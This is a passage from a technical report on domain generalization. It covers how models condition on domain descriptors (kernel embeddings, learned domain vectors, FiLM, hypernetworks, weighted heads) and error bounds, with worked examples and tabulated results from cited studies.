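Ψ(S) = (1/n) · Σ k(x_i, ·)

With a Gaussian kernel, the summary is the average of smooth bumps centered on each input, which amounts to a smoothed histogram of the set. The squared distance between two summaries is the average kernel value within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. For A and B, with k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), that is 0.509 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.135, or about 0.75. The summaries differ even though nobody specified the product of the coordinates as a feature.

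For Gaussian and other sufficiently rich kernels, two different distributions never have the same embedding, whereas they can have the same averages over a finite list of features. But comparing two samples of 20,000 cells requires computing 400 million kernel values. To reduce the computation, Blanchard and colleagues also used an approximation that averages a finite list of features of each input, which are randomly chosen sines and cosines rather than features learned in training.

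### Learning which features to average

Developers can train φ to recognise domains or to improve the final prediction. Dubey, Ramanathan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Methods for Real-World Domain Generalization*, chose to train it to recognise domains. At each training step they drew a few domains, usually four, and two batches of images from each. They averaged the features of the first batch to get the domain's vector μ(D). For each image in the second batch, they then calculated the probability that it came from a given domain:

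p(x from D) = exp(−‖μ(D) − φ(x)‖²) / Σ_i exp(−‖μ(D_i) − φ(x)‖²)

Training raises this probability for the correct domain, which pulls images from the same domain together and pushes those from different domains apart. It requires only images grouped by domain, not object labels.

They tested the method on Geo-YFCC, a collection of about 1.1 million photographs from 62 countries. Each country was a domain, and 15 countries were held out for testing. Countries on the same continent ended up with similar vectors, although training used no information about continents. The model had to choose among 1,261 object categories, which explains the low accuracies in the table.

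| Descriptor of the held-out country | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 22.4 |
| Average features of the pooled model | 23.0 |
| Average features trained by the method above | 23.4 |
| Average features of a network trained to name the country | 23.5 |
| Vector of a different, randomly chosen country | 21.3 |

The average features of an ordinary classifier already gave more than half of the gain. The two methods of special training each added another 0.4 or 0.5 points. On an artificial dataset made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method described above was 1.7 points better than the other.

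Features that identify the domain may not matter for the label. For example, typical camera quality may differ between countries' photographs without changing what counts as a stove. Müller and colleagues therefore train the set encoder together with the rest of the model on the prediction task. This encourages the encoder's summary of the domain to keep only what improves predictions, but makes it depend more heavily on the training labels.

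More elaborate summaries don't always improve accuracy. In the Amazon experiment with new reviewers, Zhu and colleagues compared a plain average of a reviewer's text features with a summary in which small neural networks learned both φ and ρ. The two summaries gave almost the same accuracy, at 68.2% to 68.3% with one language model and about 73.2% with the other.

A summary also depends on which inputs happen to be in the context set. The random error of an average over n inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. On Geo-YFCC, accuracy was nearly constant for sets of 50 to 2,000 images and fell only for smaller sets. Domains that are more alike need larger sets to tell them apart, so 50 images will not always be enough.

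### Speaker vectors in speech recognition

Speech recognition has long used such a summary, the *i-vector*, which is a list of numbers describing how one person's speech differs from an average speaker's. Software calculates it from recordings of that person, without a transcript, by measuring how the sounds deviate from a statistical model fitted to many speakers. The recogniser receives the same vector alongside every short slice of that person's audio.

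Saon, Soltau and colleagues (2013), in *Speaker Adaptation of Neural Network Acoustic Models Using I-Vectors*, trained recognisers on 300 hours of telephone conversations. Adding i-vectors reduced word errors by about 10%, equivalent to going from 20 wrong words in a hundred to 18. Older methods that adjusted the audio features to each speaker did about as well, but had to process the recording more than once.

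Many later speech recognisers don't use a speaker vector. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, works directly from 30-second segments of audio. One plausible reason for leaving out the vector is that 30 seconds of speech already contains most of the information it would add. Speaker vectors are still common in systems that imitate a particular voice or pick out one speaker from several.

### Why the number of domains is the sample size

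A model learns from individual examples how labels depend on inputs, but it learns how that relation changes with the descriptor by comparing domains. When learning this change, the model has only one observation per domain, however many examples each domain contains.

Suppose that y = b(m) · x, where the slope b depends on a single number m that describes the domain. There are two training domains, with m = 1 and m = 3, and their slopes are 2 and 4. A straight line through these two points gives b(m) = m + 1. But every function of the form

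b(m) = m + 1 + c · (m − 1)(m − 3)

also fits both domains perfectly, whatever the value of c, because the last term is zero at m = 1 and m = 3. For a new domain with m = 5, the predicted slope is 6 if c = 0, 14 if c = 1 and −2 if c = −1. Even at m = 2, between the training domains, the three slopes are 3, 2 and 4.

A million more examples from the same two domains would make the estimated slopes at 1 and 3 more precise but would not help determine c. A third domain at m = 2 would determine c, but more complicated curves could still pass through all three points. The model's design or training therefore has to favour some curves over others, usually smooth ones. With more domains, predictions depend less on that preference.

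Blanchard and colleagues put this into a general error bound. They assume N training domains, drawn at random from the same population as future domains, with n labelled examples in each. The bound limits the gap between a predictor's average loss on the training data and its expected loss in a new domain whose input distribution is known exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

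c · [ R·B_k·L_ℓ · ( B_k′·L_K · ((log N + log(1/δ))/n)^(α/2) + B_K/√N ) + B_ℓ · √(log(1/δ)/N) ]

for every predictor up to a given complexity. The symbols mean:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A fixed number that doesn't depend on the data |
| R | The largest complexity allowed for the predictor, measured by its norm |
| L_ℓ, B_ℓ | How fast the loss can change with the prediction, and how large it can be |
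| B_k, B_k′, B_K | Limits on the size of the kernels that compare inputs, build the summaries and compare the summaries |
| L_K, α | How smoothly the comparison of summaries responds to small changes in them; α = 1 for a Gaussian-type kernel |

The term with n in the denominator comes from the summaries. Each training domain's distribution is known only through n inputs, so its summary is slightly wrong, and more inputs reduce this error. The log N appears because all N summaries have to be accurate at once. The two terms with N in the denominator come from having seen only a sample of domains. They remain even when n is infinite, and halving them requires four times as many domains.

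The table compares the two sources of error for three ways of dividing ten million labelled examples, with α = 1, the constants set to 1 and δ left out.

| Domains (N) | Examples per domain (n) | Error from summaries, √(log N / n) | Error from few domains, 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.316 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.339 | 0.003 |

With ten domains, nearly all of the bound comes from the small number of domains, and more examples from the same ten would hardly change it. With 100,000 domains, each domain has too few inputs to describe it well. The figures show why a dataset with many examples can still be small for this purpose, but they aren't forecasts of actual errors, because the constants are unknown and the bound is only an upper limit.

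Experiments show a similar pattern. Dubey and colleagues varied the number of domains in their artificial ImageNet dataset while keeping the total number of images constant. Their conditioned model became more accurate on new domains as the number of training domains rose to 100, then slightly less accurate beyond that. In a test on flow cytometry data, Blanchard and colleagues varied the number of training patients from 5 to 20 and the number of cells per patient from 32 to 16,384. For a given number of cells per patient, their method's error fell as they added patients.

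Common image benchmarks have far fewer domains. PACS, for example, has only three training domains. Dubey and colleagues considered this too few to learn good domain vectors, so they created artificial domains by blending batches of images from two real ones. Their conditioned model then averaged 64.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for the pooled model. Blending produces domains that lie between the known ones, but it cannot supply a kind of domain that is missing from the data.

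The number of training domains also limits how detailed a descriptor should be. A longer list of facts identifies the domain more exactly and so lowers the best possible error, but each added fact is another way the labelling rule might vary, which the model has to learn from the same number of domains. If the list is long enough to be different for every training domain, a flexible model can use it to learn a separate rule for each one instead of learning how the rule depends on the facts.

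### What the annotator experiment measured

This possibility matters for the largest gain that Zhu and colleagues report. They trained BERT to predict which of five sentiment labels, from very negative to very positive, a particular annotator had given a sentence. The descriptor, added as text after the sentence, was a profile of the annotator with twelve fields: age, race, whether they were Hispanic or Latino, where they grew up, where they lived, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender.

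Another version of the experiment kept the language models fixed and trained only a small classifier on their features. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and profile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully trained | 49.1 | 90.5 | 41.4 |
| DistilBERT features, linear classifier | 45.9 | 46.4 | 0.6 |
| DistilBERT features, small neural network | 55.1 | 78.5 | 23.4 |
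| Multilingual BERT features, linear classifier | 43.1 | 43.9 | 0.9 |
| Multilingual BERT features, small neural network | 53.9 | 83.4 | 29.5 |

A model needs some information about the annotator to score as high as 90.5%, because annotators often give the same sentence different labels. Deng and colleagues, who used the same data, report how many sentences received one, two, three or more different labels. Their counts imply that a model that sees only the sentence must get at least a third of the labels in the whole dataset wrong, even if it has memorised every sentence. It is unclear whether the model learned from the profile how people of a certain age or background tend to judge sentences, or learned to recognise individual annotators.

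The experiment had no held-out domains, as this report uses the term, because every test annotator also appeared in the training data. Zhu and colleagues count 1,481 annotators in the training data and 878 in the test data, and Deng and colleagues give 1,481 as the number in the entire dataset, so the 878 must be among the training annotators. Deng and colleagues also confirm that their training and test sets share the same annotators. Each annotator supplied about 40 training labels on average.

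The test sentences appear to be new, since they come from blog posts about age and the training sentences come from a collection of tweets, but Zhu and colleagues report no check for duplicates. The 59,235 training "sentences" are individual labels, and each sentence has four or five labels. The dataset has only about 14,100 different sentences, and the 1,419 test labels belong to roughly 330 of them.

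Twelve fields could easily be enough to distinguish most of the 1,481 annotators from one another. Even if each field had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 combinations, and fields such as age and region have many more values. Some combinations are much more common than others, so not every profile was necessarily unique. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many profiles were unique.

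The gap between the linear classifiers and the small neural networks is consistent with the networks recognizing individual annotators. As in the test on image styles, a linear classifier can use a profile only to shift each label's score by the same amount for every sentence. A neural network can respond to combinations of profile values, so it could identify an annotator by their exact set of twelve values and learn that person's habits. But it could equally learn a real interaction, for example that older annotators react more strongly to sentences about old age, and we can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

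Another result suggests that the profile's separate fields held little information about annotators' general rating habits. Deng and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the sentence and always predicts the label that the annotator used most often in training. It was right 49.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always predicting the most common label overall. Both linear classifiers scored below 49.5% even with the sentence and the profile, so they evidently extracted from the profiles little of the information that a simple count of each annotator's past labels would have provided.

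Other results suggest that the profile may do more than identify the annotator. When Deng and colleagues wrote the annotator's identifier into the text, BERT's accuracy on this dataset fell from 47.1% to 39.2%, although the identifier names the annotator perfectly. Using a learned vector for each annotator instead raised accuracy only to 60.2%. Adding a second vector, built from the labels the annotator had given to other sentences, raised it to 64.6%, still far below the 90.5% achieved with the profile.

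However, Deng and colleagues trained for 3 passes through the data, while Zhu and colleagues trained for 10 with a learning rate five times as high, which gives a model more opportunity to memorise individuals. A profile made of ordinary words may also be easier for BERT to use than an arbitrary number. Deng and colleagues did find some connection between demographics and labelling. When they grouped the annotators by their label-based vectors, the most common demographic features differed from group to group.

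The closest evidence on new annotators comes from a test in which Deng and colleagues held out 30% of the annotators. On the sentiment data, BERT scored 43.9% from the sentence alone, 40.8% with a vector for the annotator and 37.0% with the label-based vector. Both vectors had helped greatly with known annotators, so a large gain for known people can vanish or reverse for new ones. But the test is not direct evidence about profiles, which, unlike learned vectors, are available for people the model has never encountered.

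We therefore cannot tell from the published results how much of the 41.4-point gain would remain for a new annotator. Most of it might remain if people with similar profiles judge sentences alike, or almost none if the model learned to recognise 1,481 individuals. Retraining the model with some annotators held out would answer the question, but Zhu and colleagues report no such run. Until someone does this, the 90.5% is evidence that a model can learn the habits of annotators in its training data, and developers should not expect a similar gain for new ones. The Amazon experiment did test new reviewers, and the gain was 1.2 points.

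## Building the description into the model and training it

Where developers feed the descriptor into the model limits which differences between domains the model can learn. In a simple example, y equals x in domain 1 and −x in domain 2, and the descriptor m is 1 in domain 1 and −1 in domain 2. The two domains supply the same number of data points, and in each domain x has a mean of zero and a variance of σ².

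### Joining the descriptor to the input

The simplest method is to append m to the list of input features. A linear layer then computes

W_x · x + W_m · m + b.

The term W_m · m is the same for every input from a domain. Joining a descriptor to a layer's input is therefore equivalent to adding an offset that depends on the descriptor, as *Feature-wise transformations* explains.

In the example, a linear model with the descriptor joined on predicts w·x + v·m + b. Its squared error, averaged over both domains, is

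(1 + w²) · σ² + v² + b².

This is lowest when w, v and b are all zero, so the best such model predicts zero everywhere and has an error of σ², just like a pooled linear model. A model that predicts m · x makes no errors. Although the descriptor identifies the domain perfectly and the domains could hardly differ more, the joined model gains nothing, because the descriptor can shift only the model's intercept and the domains differ in slope.

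An offset helps when domains differ in their average label. If x had an average of 2 in both domains, the best joined model would predict 2 in domain 1 and −2 in domain 2, and the error would fall from σ² + 4 to σ². *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (2016) relies on such offsets to treat similar-looking samples differently when they come from different domains. A joined descriptor can also take any value, which suits a sensor that drifts gradually.

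A neural network with a hidden layer can get around the limitation. For x between −1 and 1, this function fits both domains exactly:

|x + m| − 1 = max(0, x + m) + max(0, −x − m) − 1.

The network needs only two hidden units. The descriptor still changes only their intercepts, but this determines which unit is active, and the units have opposite slopes. When x is outside the training range, however, the network can be wrong. For x = −3 in domain 1, it predicts 1 instead of −3. For a new domain with m = 0, it predicts |x| − 1, whereas the model that multiplies predicts zero. Training data from the two domains with x between −1 and 1 cannot determine which prediction is right.

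Adding the description to the input as text is less restrictive. In the annotator experiment, BERT's input was the sentence followed by the profile, so its attention layers could multiply features of words in the sentence with features of words in the profile.

### Shared weights and separate weights

Another solution is to give each domain its own slope. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, did this by copying the input features before passing them to an ordinary learning algorithm. With two domains, the new inputs are

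Φ₁(x) = (x, x, 0) and Φ₂(x) = (x, 0, x).

Both domains share the first copy, and each also has its own copy. With K domains there are K + 1 copies. The weight in domain d is the sum of a shared weight and the domain's own weight. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) writes out this form as the starting point for a neural-network version. In the slope example, the shared weight is 0 and the domains' own weights are 1 and −1.

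Daumé illustrates the idea with software that labels parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and in reviews of computer hardware. "The" is a determiner in both, so the model can learn this with the shared copy. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the newspaper and more often a noun in the reviews, so the model needs the separate copies for that word.

Learning algorithms usually penalise the sum of the squared weights, and with this arrangement the penalty favours agreement between domains. When the slope is 1 in both domains, the smallest possible penalty is 2/3, with a shared weight of 2/3 and an own weight of 1/3 for each domain. When the slopes are 1 and −1, the smallest penalty is 2. The model therefore learns different rules only if they improve the fit to the data enough to offset the larger penalty.

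Daumé tested the method on 20 combinations of task and target domain, each with a small labelled training set from the target. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels for five of them.

| Task and target domain | Pooled data | Target data only | Shared and separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, medical abstracts | 5.43 | 4.15 | 3.61 |
| Names, Usenet posts | 2.48 | 2.46 | 1.91 |
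| Phrases, Switchboard | 4.50 | 4.15 | 3.51 |
| Phrases, Brown corpus section "cm" | 3.14 | 6.59 | 4.89 |
| Phrases, Brown corpus section "cr" | 5.71 | 9.13 | 6.30 |

In 12 of the 20 cases, the copies gave the lowest error of eight methods or came within 0.02 points of it. In the other eight, all sections of the Brown corpus, they did worse than simple pooling. A model trained only on the other domains also beat one trained only on the target there. Daumé's explanation is that these domains are too similar for separate weights to justify the extra data they need.

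The separate copies cannot help in a held-out domain, because no copy was trained for it. Daumé shows that copying features doubles the computed similarity of two inputs when they come from the same domain. Blanchard and colleagues tried this same rule on blood cells, with τ = 0.5, and it helped slightly with known patients but not with new ones.

Keeping a full copy of a large pre-trained model's weights for each source would take a lot of storage, so developers can add a small set of learned parameters for each source instead. An *adapter* for source d changes a layer's output from W·x to W·x + B_d·A_d·x. If A_d reduces 512 features to 8 and B_d expands them back to 512, each source needs 8,192 extra numbers instead of the 262,144 in a full copy of W. A *soft prompt* is a short list of learned vectors that the model processes before the input, as if they were words.

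Either an adapter or a prompt could suit robot data, because robots differ in their cameras, joints and control signals but also have much in common. All robots would share the main network, and each would have its own adapter or prompt. As with the learned vectors for annotators, however, a new robot arm would have neither until someone trained one on demonstrations with that arm. A network could instead generate the adapter from a description of the arm, but it would have to learn to do this from only one case per robot in the data.

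### Scaling features and generating weights

*Feature-wise linear modulation*, or FiLM, multiplies each hidden feature by one number and adds another, and it computes both numbers from the descriptor:

FiLM(h, m) = γ(m) ⊙ h + β(m).

Here h is the list of hidden features and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The functions γ and β are usually small neural networks that developers train together with the main model. Setting γ(m) = m and β(m) = 0 solves the slope example. *Conditional normalisation* does almost the same, but first rescales each feature to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

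FiLM can strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature, but it doesn't mix features. A *hypernetwork* can mix them because it generates the layer's entire weight matrix from the descriptor, so that the layer computes W(m)·x + b(m). *MetaSDF* (2020) shows that joining is the special case in which the hypernetwork generates only b, and *MultiBench* (2021) describes FiLM as the case in which the generated matrix is diagonal. The methods compare as follows for a linear layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs.

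| Method | What the descriptor controls | Numbers it must determine | Fits the slope example with a linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | The offset of each feature | 512 | No |
| FiLM | The scale and offset of each feature | 1,024 | Yes |
| Generated weights | Every weight and offset | 262,656 | Yes |

*On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) proves that the main network can be far smaller when its weights are generated from the descriptor than when the descriptor is joined to its input, and still approximate the same functions. This result concerns what a network can represent, not what it can learn from a few domains. With a descriptor of ten numbers, even a linear hypernetwork for the layer in the table would have more than 2.6 million weights. If the data come from 20 hospitals, it would have to learn those weights from only 20 descriptors.

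*Latent Field Discovery In Interacting Dynamical Systems With Neural Fields* (2023) compares FiLM with joining on simulated objects that move in a gravitational field. The mean squared error was 0.066 with FiLM and 0.147 with joining. Joining did not improve on an earlier model, LoCS, which had an error of 0.131. This is a single task, but the difference between FiLM and joining is large.

### A simulator that takes the material as an input

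Manoharan, Iqbal and Kumar (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators*, used FiLM to predict how a column of grains collapses. Their neural network represents the grains as points in a graph, and neighbouring points exchange information over ten rounds. They had trained it on one material, with an internal friction angle of 30°, and its predictions failed for other materials.

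The researchers first looked for the parts of the network that matter most when the material changes. When they retrained the whole network for a new friction angle, about 6% of the parameters accounted for nearly 85% of the total change. Retraining a single round gave almost the same error as retraining everything. They suggest that the early rounds matter because friction acts between neighbouring grains, and in the first round a point receives information only from its neighbours.

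They therefore added FiLM only to the first round and trained the network on friction angles of 20°, 25°, 35° and 40°. The scale and offset depended on both the friction angle and the current hidden features, because a material's response depends on its state. The network then predicted collapses at 22.5° and 37.5°, between the training values, and at 17.5° and 42.5°, slightly outside their range. Its errors were comparable to those of separate networks retrained for each angle.

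Cohesion, the tendency of grains to stick together, was harder and required FiLM in the first five rounds. Predictions were good between the training values and got worse outside them, though the error was still almost ten times smaller than the original network's.

The study gives less support for FiLM over joining than these results might suggest, because a network it tested with the friction angle joined to the input had errors of the same order of magnitude. That network's training was less stable, with errors that oscillated at higher learning rates. FiLM's clearer advantage was in training time and data. Training the original network took 193 hours, and adding FiLM took 2.65 hours. FiLM used 12 simulated collapses per material, and only about the first 30% of each, whereas earlier work with a joined property used 60. The two projects differed in other ways too, so FiLM may not account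 for the whole saving.

This is also an unusually favourable case for conditioning. The materials differ by a single number, their behaviour changes smoothly with that number, and the same physical equations generate all the data. A handful of training domains can then be enough, but hospitals or reviewers rarely differ in such a simple way.

### A descriptor computed from the same image

*Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation* (Monteiro, Gibert and colleagues, 2021) used FiLM without any outside information about the domain. One network learned to identify an image's domain, such as sketch or photograph. The output of one of its inner layers scaled and shifted the features of a second network, which identified the object. The researchers trained both networks together on a weighted sum of the two classification losses.

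They tested the method on PACS and on DomainNet, a larger collection with 345 categories and six domains, holding out each domain in turn. To check whether size alone explained the results, they also tested a wider network and a deeper one, both without FiLM. They tested another version with FiLM but trained it without domain labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the held-out domains.

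| Model | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.1 | 37.4 |
| Wider network | 83.5 | 37.9 |
| Deeper network | 84.0 | 38.7 |
| FiLM, trained with domain labels | 85.2 | 42.1 |
| FiLM, trained without domain labels | 85.3 | 42.0 |

FiLM improved accuracy on both datasets, but the domain labels contributed nothing measurable. A large contribution was unlikely under the criteria of Müller and colleagues, because z is a function of the image and so cannot add information about the label beyond what the image contains. The model therefore predicts from the same information as a pooled model, and its advantage must come from its unusual structure making a good rule easier to represent or learn.

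Monteiro and colleagues believe that the version without domain labels still conditions on the domain, because a linear classifier could identify the domain from that version's z in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on which domain was held out. But a linear classifier could also identify the domain from the ordinary network's features, in 90% to 98% of cases, so having features that reveal the domain is not enough to explain FiLM's advantage.

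The accuracies in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the checkpoint from each training run that was most accurate on the held-out domain. They had planned not to do this, but did so to match published results. When they chose checkpoints by accuracy on the training domains instead, FiLM's average on PACS fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. They report no such figure for the ordinary network, so the gain on PACS remains uncertain. On DomainNet, FiLM's average fell only to 41.3%, still above the 38.7% that the deeper network reached with checkpoints chosen on the held-out domain.

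A further test on PACS tried FiLM's offset and scale separately. Average accuracy was 84.0% with only the offset, 84.3% with only the scale, and 85.2% with both. Both parts seem to help, but the differences are small relative to the variation between training runs.

### Weighting the predictions of related domains

The method D3G, from *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (2023), uses the descriptor only to decide which training domains are relevant. All domains share a network e(x) that extracts features, and each training domain i has its own final layer, or *head*, h_i. The prediction for a new domain t is a weighted average of the heads' predictions:

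f_t(x) = Σ a_it · h_i(e(x)) / Σ a_it.

The weight a_it measures how closely domain i is related to domain t. It combines a fixed relation, such as whether two countries lie in the same part of Asia, with one that a small network learns from the metadata.

In the slope example, the heads predict x and −x. If a new domain gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, its predicted slope is 0.5. When the weights are never negative, the average stays within the range of the heads' predictions. If the training slopes are 2 and 4, no new domain can have a predicted slope of 6. This prevents extreme predictions but also rules out correct extrapolation.

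The paper gives an upper limit on the extra error in a new domain, up to constant factors:

B + √( C / (n · N · B^r) ).

N is the number of training domains, n the number of examples in each, C the complexity of the heads and r the number of facts in the metadata. Domains count as related if their metadata lie within a distance B of each other. The limit assumes that domains with similar metadata need similar heads. A smaller B lowers the first term because the related domains are more similar, but raises the second because there are fewer of them to average. With 1,000 training domains and B = 0.1, the number of related domains is roughly 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 for one fact, but only 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1 for three. This is another reason to prefer a short description when there are few training domains.

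The researchers tested D3G on satellite images (FMoW) and drug data (ChEMBL-STRING). In FMoW, the task is to predict the type of building or land use in an image, and each region is a domain. In ChEMBL-STRING, the task is to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein, and each protein is a domain. The table gives accuracy in the worst region for FMoW. For ChEMBL-STRING, it gives ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random binding pair above a random non-binding one. All values are percentages.

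| Model | FMoW, Asia | FMoW, worldwide | ChEMBL-STRING, larger set | ChEMBL-STRING, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, metadata joined to its features | 26.1 | 34.9 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Separate heads, equal weights | 26.9 | 35.3 | 76.2 | 73.4 |
| Separate heads, learned relations | 21.2 | 36.4 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Separate heads, fixed relations | 27.4 | 39.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| Separate heads, both relations | 28.1 | 39.5 | 78.7 | 77.2 |

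Every competing method also received the metadata, so the comparison shows that D3G used them better than a model with joined metadata did. It doesn't measure how much the metadata themselves improve predictions.

Equal weights, which ignore the descriptor, account for about a tenth of the total gain on the worldwide images and almost half on the larger drug dataset. The rest comes from weighting related domains more heavily. Learned relations alone were worse than no relations only on the Asian images, although the paper concludes this in general. In the other three columns they helped, but less than fixed relations.

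Other tests support sharing most of the network. With a separate feature extractor for each domain, accuracy on the Asian images fell from 28.1% to 23.6%, and the other three results also fell. On an artificial task, D3G reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for the next best method. However, D3G failed in test domains that had no similar training domain.

### Drawing batches by domain

Neural networks learn from small batches of examples. When the descriptor is a context set, each batch has to be organised by domain, because the model computes a summary from several inputs from one domain. Dubey and colleagues organised their batches this way.

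The way batches are drawn also determines how much each domain counts in training. If one hospital supplies 90,000 scans and nine others supply 1,000 each, a random batch of 100 scans will contain about 91 from the large hospital and one from each of the others. Drawing ten scans from each hospital instead gives all ten descriptors equal weight in training. But the model then trains on each scan from a small hospital 90 times as often as on each scan from the large one, and may memorise the small hospitals' scans.

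Daumé's experiments provide some evidence for such reweighting. Giving the other domains' examples less weight lowered the pooled model's error in 18 of the 20 cases and left it unchanged in the other two. The largest improvement, from 5.43% to 4.15%, came on the medical abstracts, where newspaper examples outnumbered medical ones by 84 to 1. These results show that a large domain can have too much influence on a pooled model and worsen its predictions in a small domain. But Daumé chose the weights to suit a known target domain with labelled data, so the results don't show that equal weights are best for a new domain.

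### Holding out domains during training

Ordinary training always tests the model on domains whose labels it is learning from, so the model can do well by memorising each domain. Developers can make training more like later use by treating some training domains as new at each step and making the model predict their labels from what it learned in the others.

D3G does this with an additional loss. For each example from domain d, it also makes a prediction with the heads of all the other domains, weighted by their relation to d. This trains the relations for how they will be used in a new domain. The researchers report better results with this loss on the satellite images and the drug data. They also chose their settings on separate validation domains, which avoids the problem that Monteiro and colleagues had on PACS.

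The additional loss can do harm when no training domain resembles the one held out. In the slope example, holding out domain 1 leaves only the head of domain 2, which predicts the opposite of the right answer. If the additional loss counts half as much as the ordinary one, the total loss is lowest with a slope of 1/3 in domain 1 and −1/3 in domain 2, so the model predicts badly even in its training domains. Holding out domains therefore works best when there are enough of them that each closely resembles some of the others.

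### Hiding the descriptor at random

A conditioned model may later have to work without a descriptor, for example because a hospital did not record its scanner. To prepare for this, developers can replace the descriptor with a marker for "unknown", written ∅, in a random share p of the training examples. The model then minimises

(1 − p) · E[loss(f(X, M), Y)] + p · E[loss(f(X, ∅), Y)].

A sufficiently flexible model learns the best conditioned prediction when it has the descriptor and the best pooled prediction when it doesn't. In the earlier example with two clinics, it would predict a 90% probability of disease for patients with the finding at clinic A, 30% at clinic B and 60% if the clinic is unknown.

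The marker for "unknown" has to differ from every real value. A zero, for example, could also be a valid measurement. The examples that get the marker have to be chosen at random. If only small rural hospitals lacked scanner records, the model would learn to treat "unknown" as a sign of a small rural hospital.

Developers can also hide each field of a description independently. If they hid each of the twelve fields in the annotator profiles half the time, the model would see a complete profile only once in 4,096 examples on average. It would learn mostly from partial profiles, which more annotators share, so it could rely less on recognising individuals.

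The evidence for hiding descriptors comes mainly from other tasks. Developers of image generators commonly hide the text prompt in some training examples so that one network can generate images with or without a prompt. Monteiro and colleagues, the D3G researchers, and Manoharan and colleagues all trained with the descriptor present, so their results don't show whether hiding it helps in new domains. It might help in cases like the experiment with held-out annotators, where the learned vectors lowered accuracy for new people. A model trained with some vectors hidden could use the "unknown" marker for new people instead. Its accuracy should then be close to that of the model that saw only the text, though Deng and colleagues did not test this.

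## Predicting in a domain that was not in the training data

Users may know nothing about a new domain, or they may have some metadata, a batch of unlabelled inputs or a few labelled examples. One formula describes the best prediction in all four cases. Suppose that every domain belongs to one of several types, t, and that the type fully determines how labels depend on inputs. If k stands for whatever the users know about the domain, then

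P(y | x, k) = Σ_t P(t | x, k) · P(y | x, t).

The best model makes one prediction for each type and averages them, with more weight on the more probable types. Knowledge about the domain changes only these weights.

In the earlier example with many clinics, half were type A and half were type B. For a patient with the finding, the probability of disease was 90% at type A clinics and 30% at type B clinics. The table shows the best prediction for such a patient at a new clinic.

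| What users know about the new clinic | Probability that it is type A | Predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 60% |
| A register that is right 90% of the time lists it as type A | 90% | 84% |
| Thousands of unlabelled records | 50% | 60% |
| One earlier patient there had the finding and the disease | 75% | 75% |
| Three earlier patients there had both | 96% | 88% |

The finding is equally common at both types of clinic, so unlabelled records don't help, and one labelled patient is more useful than thousands of them. In problems where the inputs differ between domains, unlabelled inputs can be enough.

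As with D3G's weighted heads, the average stays within the range of the predictions being averaged. If the new clinic is of neither type and only 10% of its patients with the finding have the disease, the prediction will be too high, because no choice of weights gives less than 30%. A neural network can make predictions outside that range, but its training data contain no evidence about such a clinic.

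### With only the input

A model trained with some descriptors hidden can use its "unknown" marker. A conditioned model without such a marker can make one prediction with each training domain's descriptor and average the predictions. With the descriptors of clinics A and B, it would predict 60%, like the best pooled model. Equal weights are right here only because the finding is equally common at both clinics. If 80% of clinic A's patients and 20% of clinic B's had the finding, the right weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, giving a prediction of 78%.

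Using the descriptor of a single training domain is riskier. If the model used clinic B's descriptor for every new clinic, its error would be 35%, compared with 25% for the pooled model. Dubey and colleagues saw a similar decline in performance when they gave their model the vector of a different country chosen at random.

### With metadata alone

People who have metadata can enter them into the conditioned model. But metadata often leave the type of domain uncertain, and the model should then average its predictions over the possible types. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that recommends shops and other items. A user's preferences may depend on an environment that nobody recorded. The paper's method, CILER, infers a probability distribution over environments from known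 facts about the user. It draws several environments from this distribution, predicts the user's choices in each and averages the predictions. It needs no environment labels in training and doesn't update its parameters in use.

They also prove a bound on the cost of inferring the environment badly. Let m be the known facts and t the hidden environment. The true probabilities are p*, the inferred distribution over environments is q, and p_q is the prediction that results from averaging with q. Then

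excess loss = E[KL(p*(y | m) ‖ p_q(y | m))] ≤ E[KL(p*(t | m) ‖ q(t | m))].

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives too little probability to outcomes that occur. The loss is cross-entropy, and the excess loss is measured against a model that averages with the true probabilities. The bound holds because averaging over environments cannot increase the divergence between two distributions.

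For example, suppose the register lists a clinic as type A, so the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but the model uses 0.5 and 0.5. The bound on the excess loss is then 0.37. For patients with the finding, the model predicts 60% instead of 84%, and the actual excess is 0.14. For patients without it, the probability of disease is the same in both types of clinic, so the excess is zero. A poor guess about the domain therefore adds little loss when the outcome probabilities for an input are similar across domains.

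If the model instead put all its weight on type A, the bound would be infinite, because q would give no probability to a type that does occur. But the model would predict 90% instead of 84%, and the actual excess would be only 0.02, less than with equal weights. An infinite bound doesn't limit the loss, so it doesn't prove that guessing a single domain is always bad.

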